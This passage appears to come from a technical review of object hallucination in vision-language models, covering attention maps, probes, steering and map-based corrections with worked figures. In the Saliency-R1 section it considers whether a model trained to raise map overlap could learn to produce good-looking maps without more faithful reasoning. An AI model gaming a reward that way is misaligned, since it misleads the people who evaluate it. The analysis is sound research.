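Suppose k is (3, 1) and t is (2, 0). Then k · t is 6 and |t|² is 4, so with α = 1 the edit subtracts (3, 0) and leaves (0, 1), which has no component along t. For LLaVA they set α to 3.5, which in this example gives (−7.5, 1). An edit that strong not only erases the object but pushes the image tokens well away from it. Even higher values made the captions nonsensical.

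They first tested the edit on 5,000 COCO images, using the labels to decide which objects to remove:

| | InstructBLIP | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated objects removed, one at a time | 83.3% | 86.0% |
| Real objects removed, one at a time | 16.2% | 6.9% |
| Hallucinated objects removed, all at once | 74.3% | 72.8% |
| Hallucinated objects in all captions | 4,545 → 2,672 | 4,372 → 3,348 |
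| Real objects in all captions | 14,178 → 14,189 | 15,053 → 15,061 |

LLaVA's total number of hallucinations fell by only 23 per cent, although 73 per cent of the original ones disappeared. The edited captions must therefore contain new hallucinations, about 2,160 if both figures count the same objects. The edit changes the whole description, not just one word. In one example, a caption about four men at a picnic table no longer mentions chairs or a car after the edit, but now includes several backpacks.

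In a second test, they removed every object with low internal confidence, without using labels. On 500 images, the number of hallucinated objects fell from 564 to 419 for InstructBLIP and from 583 to 444 for LLaVA, compared with ordinary beam search, which keeps several candidate captions and picks the most probable. The share of LLaVA's captions with a hallucination fell from 52.4 to 42.0 per cent. (The paper prints these two percentages under CHAIRi, but its other results indicate that they are CHAIRs.)

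False alarms are less harmful here than in the POPE example because most real objects remain after the edit. Jiang and colleagues considered this when choosing their thresholds and accepted that some real objects would be flagged.

### Sharp attention and correct answers

Across 3,090 questions, Mann and colleagues found almost no correlation between correctness and either the number of separate spots of attention (0.001, 95 per cent interval −0.034 to 0.036) or the spread of attention, measured by its entropy (−0.012, 95 per cent interval −0.047 to 0.024). These intervals are consistent with at most a very weak relationship.

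About two thirds of these questions are about counting or spatial relations, so the correlations alone do not settle the matter for hallucinated objects. But the result was the same on 1,000 adversarial POPE questions, where the AUCs for telling right from wrong answers were:

| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread and number of spots of attention | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
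| Probability of the answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the same correlations for the same 3,090 questions. It is another account of the same study, so it adds no independent evidence.

A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled answers to predict whether a new answer is correct. Mann and colleagues trained one on attention features from all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5, and it reached an AUC of 0.725. Attention therefore contains some information about errors, but the hidden state of a single layer contained much more.

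The hidden-state probe's high scores should be read with caution. They cover missed objects as well as false claims, so they are not directly comparable with AnswerMap's 0.833. The researchers kept a fifth of the data for testing. If that means 200 of the 1,000 POPE questions, Qwen2-VL made only about 25 errors in the test, since it was right 87.4 per cent of the time. The probe's advantage also varied with the task, and on general questions about photographs PaliGemma's own answer probability did better (0.892 against 0.795). A hidden-state probe also doesn't locate the misleading region, so a map is still needed for that.

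#### How attention can matter without revealing errors

Attention still mattered to the answers, since masking the most attended patches lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 points. This is consistent with the near-zero correlations because masking compares the same question with and without those patches, while the correlations were measured across different questions with the attended patches in place.

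Suppose a model attends sharply to the surfboard both when it correctly reports a surfboard and when it wrongly reports a snowboard. Hiding the surfboard would change both answers, so the model does rely on the region it attends to. But the two attention maps look alike, so we can't use them to tell which answer is wrong. The difference arises later, when the model turns the retrieved information into a word.

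Mann and colleagues support this explanation by tracking the margin between the logits of the correct token and its strongest competitor from layer to layer. At the layer where the image had its greatest effect, the feed-forward steps, rather than attention, accounted for 82 per cent of the growth in this margin in LLaVA-1.5, 68 per cent in Qwen2-VL and 48 per cent in PaliGemma. In one example, PaliGemma is asked whether a dog is wearing a collar, and its attention is concentrated in a single spot. The margin shifts towards the correct "Yes" through the first ten layers, but "No" is ahead by layer 14. The attention map does not reveal this, while the hidden-state probe flags the answer as unreliable.

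The model may not use the information that a probe picks up. Switching off five neurons that LLaVA's probe relied on lowered accuracy by 2.0 points on 200 questions, or four answers, while switching off five random neurons changed nothing. In the other two models, even switching off about half of a layer's neurons hardly affected accuracy.

### Better results in captions

The strongest evidence against dismissing attention comes from captions. Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Global Scores*, found that attention is more scattered when a VLM writes the name of a hallucinated object. They measure this in each layer with a dispersion score:

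1. Average the attention over all heads and keep the tenth of the patches with the most.
2. Group neighbouring patches and drop the smallest groups, which are often attention sinks.
3. Add up the attention in the remaining groups (m).
4. Measure how evenly attention is spread over the other patches (H, from 0 to 1).
5. Calculate the score as (1 − m) × H.

If the groups account for 60 per cent of the attention and H is 0.9, the score is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. If they account for 20 per cent and H is 0.95, the score is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, which suggests a hallucination.

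Classifiers trained on these dispersion scores from all layers reached AUCs of 0.86 on LLaVA-1.5-7B, 0.93 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.90 on InternVL2.5-8B. A second score, the similarity between the object word's hidden state and the best-matching image patches, did about as well, and combining the two improved the results. Using the whole profile across layers seems to be important, since the dispersion score's AUC on LLaVA-1.5 was at most 0.72 with only six or seven neighbouring layers.

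The same approach was much weaker on POPE. LLaVA-1.5 gave 3,339 correct answers and 217 hallucinated ones, and the combined detector had an AUC of 0.75. Nguyen and colleagues also tested the internal confidence measure from Jiang and colleagues, which scored 0.85 on captions and 0.70 on POPE.

The conflict with Mann and colleagues is smaller than it seems. Their trained attention probe and the POPE detector scored similarly on LLaVA-1.5, at 0.725 and 0.75. On yes/no questions, simple measures of sharpness fail and trained classifiers do moderately well, while the high scores come from captions. Part of the reason may be how image information reaches the answer. In the knockout experiments on LLaVA models, it reached short answers mainly through the words of the question, so the attention that leads to "Yes" may reveal little.

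Nguyen and colleagues conclude that hallucinations come mainly from the language prior rather than poor vision. Scattered attention is weak evidence for this, since attention might also scatter when a scene is too blurred or crowded for the model to pick out a clear object.

Simpler attention scores give mixed results even in captions. *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) adds up the attention from an object word to the image in the middle layers and reports an AUC of 0.90 on LLaVA-1.5-7B. When Nguyen and colleagues ran this method on their own captions, they got 0.75. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) reports 0.749 for a similar attention ratio and 0.766 for its own score, which measures how attention spreads over segments of the image.

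### Where the word stands in the caption

Attention to the image may help flag hallucinated objects in captions partly because of where those objects appear in the text. In *HaloProbe*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) studied LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions of 5,000 COCO images. Attention to the image fell as a caption got longer, and hallucinated objects tended to come late, so real objects received more attention on average. But at the same position in the caption, hallucinated objects often received as much attention as real ones, or more.

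This reversal is called Simpson's paradox, and an example with invented numbers shows how it works:

| | Real objects | Hallucinated objects |
|---|---|---|
| Attention early in the caption | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Attention late in the caption | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Share that comes early | 80% | 20% |
| Average attention | 0.26 | 0.16 |

Hallucinated objects get more attention than real ones both early and late in a caption, yet their overall average is much lower. Repetition has a similar effect, because the first mention of an object draws more attention to the image than later ones, and captions repeat real objects more often. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference between real and hallucinated objects almost disappeared.

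A detector trained on attention could therefore partly learn a word's position in the caption. That would help with ordinary captions but fail if the hallucination came first. The same problem could affect detectors that use attention to the text. Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, flag an object when the model attends strongly to the words it has already written. Later words have more text before them, so this score may also rise with position. The classifier in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) combines changes in attention between layers with a more direct sign of dependence on the image, the answer's probability before and after masking.

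HaloProbe handles position and repetition separately. One classifier estimates from these two alone how likely the object is to be real (g). A second uses attention in each layer and head, along with the model's confidence, and learns from data in which real and hallucinated objects are equally common at each position and level of repetition (f). The two estimates combine by Bayes' rule:

p(real) = f × g ÷ (f × g + (1 − f) × (1 − g))

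Suppose the internal signals count against an object, with f = 0.3. If the caption mentions the object early and repeats it, g might be 0.95, and the probability that the object is real is still 0.89. If the caption mentions it only once, late on, g might be 0.6, and that probability falls to 0.39.

On LLaVA-1.5, this detector had an AUC of 0.935 and classified about 90 per cent of the objects correctly. But calling every object real would have been correct more than 84 per cent of the time. Zohrabi and colleagues give precision and recall only for real objects, but those figures imply that the detector catches about 60 per cent of the hallucinated objects and that about three quarters of its flags are correct. That share of correct flags is far higher than the 15 per cent in the POPE example, partly because hallucinations made up about a sixth of the objects in these captions, compared with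 an eighteenth of the "Yes" answers on POPE.

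## Using maps to correct answers

Researchers have used maps to correct answers in three ways: enlarging the mapped region and asking again, adjusting the model's hidden states, and training the model to draw on the right regions. All three can be applied to new questions whose correct answers are unknown, whereas EAGLE's removals require the correct answer in advance.

### Enlarging the mapped region

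The surfboard in the example photograph may cover only about 19 of LLaVA-1.5's image tokens, and its fin may be smaller than one token. Cropping the photograph around the board and enlarging the crop makes the board cover many more tokens.

Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, tested how much size matters. They grouped TextVQA questions by the share of the image that the relevant text occupies. They then gave each model a square crop around the text, based on a human annotation, in addition to the full image. The accuracies were:

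| Model | Crop | Text under 0.5% of image | 0.5 to 5% | 5% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 39.4% | 47.7% | 50.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Human | 70.0% | 65.4% | 57.0% |
| GPT-4o | None | 65.8% | 72.8% | 69.2% |
| GPT-4o | Human | 75.6% | 81.3% | 71.7% |

They conclude that small size causes errors. However, the crop also shows the model where the answer is, so the gain combines the effects of size and location. Drawing a frame around the text without enlarging it would help separate the two.

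The models often attend to the right place without this help. In most layers, they gave the annotated box more attention than an average box of the same size, even when they answered wrongly. The model's own attention can therefore choose the crop:

1. Record the attention from the start of the answer to each image token in a middle layer, averaged over the heads.
2. Divide it by the same token's attention when the prompt is "Write a general description of the image."
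3. Slide windows of several sizes over the result and find the position with the highest total for each size.
4. Choose the window whose total differs most from those of neighbouring positions.
5. Resize this part of the image to the model's input size and add its tokens to those of the full image.

The division removes much of the effect of attention sinks. For example, a sink that receives 0.40 of the attention with both prompts has a score of 1, while a surfboard patch that receives 0.06 with the question and 0.02 with the general prompt has a score of 3.

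These are the results for LLaVA-1.5, including a version that multiplies attention by its gradient instead:

| Benchmark | No crop | Relative attention | Attention × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | 47.8% | 55.2% | 56.1% |
| V\* | 42.4% | 62.3% | 57.1% |
| POPE | 85.3% | 87.3% | 87.0% |
| GQA | 60.5% | 61.0% | 61.0% |

The large gain on V\* comes mostly from an extra step, in which the researchers split its high-resolution images into blocks and made a map of each block. Without this step, relative attention reached only 47.6 per cent. On POPE, accuracy does not show whether the crops removed false claims or helped the model find objects it had missed.

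The choice of region mattered on TextVQA. When external tools such as an object detector chose the crop, LLaVA-1.5 reached at most 49.4 per cent. *Towards Perceiving Small Visual Details in Zero-shot Visual Question Answering* (2023) points out that such tools bring in outside knowledge. A gain from the model's own maps is therefore better evidence that the model had found the right place but missed the detail.

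The method adds about 1.2 seconds per question for LLaVA-1.5 on a GPU. Because it enlarges only one region, it helps less with questions about counting or relations between objects.

### AnswerMap's crop test

*AnswerMap* reports a much smaller gain on a newer model, Qwen3-VL-4B. The method draws a box around the map's eight highest-scoring cells and widens it by 18 per cent on each side. It then adds the crop as a second image and tells the model that this is a close-up of the region most relevant to the question. On 500 TextVQA questions, the published percentages correspond to these counts:

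| Added crop | Accuracy | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | – | – |
| Map's region | 92.4% | 21 of 42 (50%) | 17 of 458 (4%) |
| Random region | 89.0% | 16 of 42 (38%) | 29 of 458 (6%) |

The abstract's claim that the crop "fixes half of the model's wrong answers" is accurate but leaves out the 17 correct answers it made wrong. The net gain is four answers, or 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The map's crop did better than the random one by 17 answers overall, mainly because it spoiled fewer correct answers, since it corrected only five more errors.

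The crop would help most if it were added only when the original answer was wrong. With a perfect error detector, the map's crop would raise accuracy to 95.8 per cent and the random crop to 94.8 per cent, so most of the improvement would come from knowing which answers to change.

The random control may also differ in size from the map's crop. In AnswerMap's deletion test, the highest-scoring cells need not touch. If the random region was eight scattered cells, a box around them would usually cover most of the image, so the model would have received nearly a second copy of it. A compact random crop would then be a fairer comparison.

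The gain was small partly because Qwen3-VL-4B received images up to 1,280 pixels long and had few errors left to correct. LLaVA-1.5 works with much smaller images, so a crop gives it more new detail.

The crop test did not cover hallucinated objects, and the wording of its prompt could mislead a model about them. If the prompt describes a close-up of the surfboard as "the region most relevant to the question", the model may take the surfboard for the snowboard it was asked about. A neutral description of the second image would avoid this.

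### Steering hidden states with VaLSe

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing It or Not?*, use maps to find an adjustment to the model's hidden states that reduces hallucination. Their method, VaLSe, prepares this adjustment once for each model:

1. Ask the model for short descriptions of 200 COCO images.
2. Select the words that depend strongly on the image. For LLaVA-1.5, the log-likelihood ratio between the real image and a noise image must exceed 3, which means that the real image makes the word at least 20 times as likely.
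3. Map each word with Chefer's method, and suppress positions that are also bright for a token without meaning.
4. Hide the low-scoring parts of the image with its average colour, leaving mainly the described objects.
5. Run the model on the original and the masked image with the same description. In each layer, subtract the feed-forward output for the original from that for the masked image, which gives a difference vector e_n for image n.
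6. Find the unit vector v that makes Σ_n (e_n · v)² as large as possible.

For every new image, VaLSe then changes the feed-forward output x in each layer:

x ← x + βv

The strength β is usually 0.4 or 0.5. Suppose two images give the differences (3, 0) and (5, 0). Then v is (1, 0), and with β = 0.5 an output of (0.2, 0.7) becomes (0.7, 0.7). The formula in the sixth step fits −v equally well, so anyone who reimplements it has to choose the sign that points from the original images to the masked ones.

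The vector v is the same for every new image. VaLSe does not map the surfboard photograph before answering, so a corrected answer would not show whether the surfboard caused the error. ProjectAway, the editing method described earlier, is more specific because it removes the direction of a named object.

#### Fewer hallucinations in captions, more on POPE

The main results, before and after steering, were:

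| Measure | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Captions with a hallucination (CHAIRs) | 47.8% → 36.2% | 44.4% → 39.6% |
| Hallucinated share of objects (CHAIRi) | 13.4% → 10.0% | 8.7% → 8.7% |
| Descriptions with a hallucination (AMBER) | 32.5% → 28.0% | 58.3% → 49.1% |
| Real objects mentioned (AMBER) | 50.6% → 51.2% | 71.7% → 70.3% |
| POPE accuracy | 81.4% → 82.7% | 84.4% → 86.3% |
| POPE F1 | 79.7% → 84.1% | 82.4% → 85.8% |

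AMBER is a benchmark of 1,004 images that also measures how many of the real objects a description covers. On MMHal-Bench, which has 96 open questions, the number of hallucinated answers fell from 58 to 54 for LLaVA-1.5 and from 37 to 31 for Qwen2-VL.

The captions clearly improved, but the POPE scores hide a problem. Let t be the share of present objects that the model confirms and f the share of absent objects that it wrongly confirms. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, as in the standard version of POPE,

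accuracy = (t + 1 − f) ÷ 2

F1 = 2t ÷ (1 + t + f)

Solving these equations for LLaVA-1.5 shows that t rose from about 73 to 92 per cent, while f rose from about 10 to 26 per cent. For Qwen2-VL, f rose from about 4 to 10 per cent. If the published scores are correct, VaLSe made both models say "Yes" more often, and they missed fewer real objects but made more than twice as many false claims about absent ones.

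#### Loss of detail

The captions stayed about as long as before and mentioned about as many of the annotated objects. With a limit of 64 tokens, LLaVA-1.5's average caption length fell from 54.7 to 54.5, and its F1 score for objects fell from 73.2 to 72.3. With a limit of 512 tokens, F1 did not fall. Qwen2-VL's coverage on AMBER dropped by 1.4 points.

These measures depend on annotations, so they can miss the loss of small details that annotators left out. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 correctly mentions a handbag that COCO's annotations omit. CHAIR counts the handbag as a hallucination, so the score improves when the model stops mentioning it. Chen, Zheng and colleagues include the handbag among the errors that VaLSe mitigates, although they acknowledge that the word was correct. They also say that VaLSe directs the model towards the main objects and away from ambiguous regions, which could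 remove other correct details.

#### How much the maps contribute

To test whether the maps were needed, they also built steering vectors from randomly masked images. Without steering, 20.2 per cent of LLaVA-1.5's short captions contained a hallucination. This fell to 17.2 per cent with random masks and 15.4 per cent with masks based on the maps, so random masking alone produced 3.0 points of the 4.8-point reduction. Masks based on the maps also did better at the other three masking percentages tested, by 1.2 to 1.6 points, but CHAIRi was almost the same with both kinds of mask.

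The colour used to fill the hidden areas mattered at least as much. With map-based masks, using black instead of the average colour raised the share from 15.4 to 18.2 per cent. Part of VaLSe's effect may come from a general difference between full and partly hidden images. Steering towards partly hidden images could make the model mention fewer background objects, whether or not the masks followed the right regions.

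### Rewarding maps during training with Saliency-R1

*Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) changes the weights of Qwen2.5-VL, training it to write reasoning whose maps fall on the region that annotators marked as necessary for the answer. Training requires a map for every response, so the mapping method has to be fast.

#### Splitting the logit among image tokens

What attention adds to the hidden state at the answer position is a sum over earlier tokens, so one can calculate what each image token p contributed directly to the logit of the generated word:

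c(p) = Σ α(p) × f(p) · u, summed over all layers and heads

Here α(p) is the attention weight on the token, f(p) is its value vector after the head's output matrix, and u is the word's vector in the output layer. If the weight is 0.2 and f(p) · u is 3, that head contributes 0.6 to the logit. The method sets negative totals to zero and arranges the results as a map.

This calculation leaves out feed-forward steps and indirect paths through other tokens. Gong and colleagues admit that their maps may be less faithful than those from gradients or perturbation, but accept this to save time. They cite earlier work to argue that direct contributions dominate. That is hard to reconcile with VTRACE's results, in which most of the image's credit came through indirect paths.

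The maps still did fairly well in deletion tests on COCO captions with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. Removing the top 5 per cent of pixels reduced the normalized log-likelihood to 71.0 per cent, compared with 76.4 per cent for AttnLRP, the next best method. TAM did better on insertion, with 23.5 against 14.4 when 15 per cent of the pixels were restored. The comparison included gradient methods but no perturbation methods such as EAGLE, so it tests only part of the admission.

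#### Following the image through the reasoning

For an answer that follows written reasoning, the method replaces α(p) with a product of two attention weights, added up over all reasoning tokens t:

α̃(p) = Σ_t α(p to t) × α(t to answer)

If "bindings" places 0.1 of its attention on a surfboard patch, and the answer places 0.5 of its attention on "bindings", this route contributes 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The formula excludes direct links from the image to the answer because the goal is for the answer to depend on the reasoning.

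Both weights come from the same layer and head, but information that moves from the patch to "bindings" in layer 10 can reach the answer only from layer 11 onwards. The product therefore only roughly indicates a possible route, and the caption tests do not establish that it is accurate for reasoned answers.

#### The reward

The map's overlap with the annotated box gives the third part of the reward:

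overlap = map score inside the box ÷ total map score

reward = accuracy (0 or 1) + format (0 or 1) + overlap

The training algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), samples eight responses to each question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Responses with above-average rewards become more likely, and the others become less likely. If all eight answers are correct and well formatted, their rewards differ only because of the overlap, so a response with an overlap of 0.40 becomes more likely relative to one with 0.20.

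The overlap is a ratio, so it does not depend on how much image information passes through the reasoning. A very faint map gets the full overlap reward if it lies entirely inside the box, even though Gong and colleagues expect reasoning that ignores the image to get a low reward.

#### Results

They first trained the model on about 273,000 examples of written reasoning and then used GRPO on 8,080 questions with annotated boxes. The table compares the original 7-billion-parameter model with versions trained with and without the overlap reward. The averages in the last row come from their published scores on nine benchmarks:

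| Measure | Original | Without overlap reward | Saliency-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map score inside the box | 19.3% | 25.3% | 30.1% |
| Highest point inside the box | 24.5% | 32.6% | 38.6% |
| POPE F1 | 86.7% | 87.3% | 88.1% |
| Average of nine benchmarks | 65.1% | 67.1% | 68.6% |

The overlap reward adds about 1.5 points to the average. More than half of this gain comes from SalBench, a test of finding the odd one out in a picture. The reward adds 0.8 points on POPE, but the smaller 3-billion-parameter model had the same POPE score before and after training. VaLSe's results show that a higher F1 can come with more false claims.

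The overlap reward is also limited as a remedy for hallucinations, because a box can only mark something that is in the picture. In the snowboard question there is no snowboard to mark, so there is no obvious way to use the reward to teach the model to answer "No".

#### Whether the model learns to produce good-looking maps

Higher overlap after training is weak evidence of better reasoning, because the training rewarded overlap. GRPO makes responses with higher rewards more likely, so a model could learn to use words that produce maps overlapping the box. For example, the model might name the object in the box several times, even if the repetition had no effect on its answer.

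Some results suggest that the model learned more than that. One version's average rose from 66.0 to 68.0 per cent in a GRPO stage that rewarded only overlap, not correct answers. Gong and colleagues also added noise to the images. If we read their results columns in the order that fits their description, mild noise inside the box lowered accuracy by 16.4 points in the trained model and 10.0 in the original. The trained model evidently relied more on the marked region, though it also had more correct answers to lose. They report that background noise harmed the trained model less than the original, but in their results it lowered accuracy by 8.0 points after training and 6.9 before.

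Better answers do not prove that the maps are faithful either. When the reward used plain attention maps, the POPE score was 88.3, slightly higher than with the paper's own maps. Crude maps may be enough for the reward to favour responses that mention the right object. The most direct check would be to repeat the deletion test on the trained model and on a version trained without the overlap reward. If the model trained with the reward has higher overlap but deleting its highlighted regions has less effect, it has probably learned to produce maps that look better without being more faithful.

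### What a correction proves about the cause

A correction shows that the model can answer correctly under the changed conditions, but the original error may have had a different cause from the one the correction seems to address. In the earlier example, the language prior and the photograph together gave the false answer "Yes" log-odds of 0.5. If a close-up of the fin adds −1.0, the total becomes −0.5 and the model answers "No", although the language prior and the misleading evidence from the full photograph are unchanged.

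Controls can show how much of an improvement depends on the map. All three methods have one:

| Method and measure | No change | Control | With the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap, errors corrected | 0 of 42 | 16 (random crop) | 21 |
| VaLSe, captions with a hallucination | 20.2% | 17.2% (random masks) | 15.4% |
| Saliency-R1, average score | 65.1% | 67.1% (no overlap reward) | 68.6% |

In each case, the control produced more than half of the improvement, but the totals do not show whether it corrected the same errors. In AnswerMap's test, the map's crop corrected at least 5 errors that the random crop did not, and possibly as many as 21 if the two crops corrected entirely different errors.

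When a random change to the image also corrects an answer, the model may have been almost undecided, or the random change may have affected the same cause as the change guided by the map. For example, a random crop can include the relevant region, and a random mask can hide a misleading background. A successful random change therefore does not show that the region on the map was irrelevant.

For the false snowboard, a researcher could add a close-up of the surfboard and record the change in z_yes − z_no. They could repeat this with 20 crops of the same size from other parts of the photograph, using the same neutral prompt. If only the surfboard's close-up lowers the difference substantially, the extra detail on the surfboard probably corrected the answer. To test whether the surfboard also caused the original "Yes", they would have to hide it in the full photograph.
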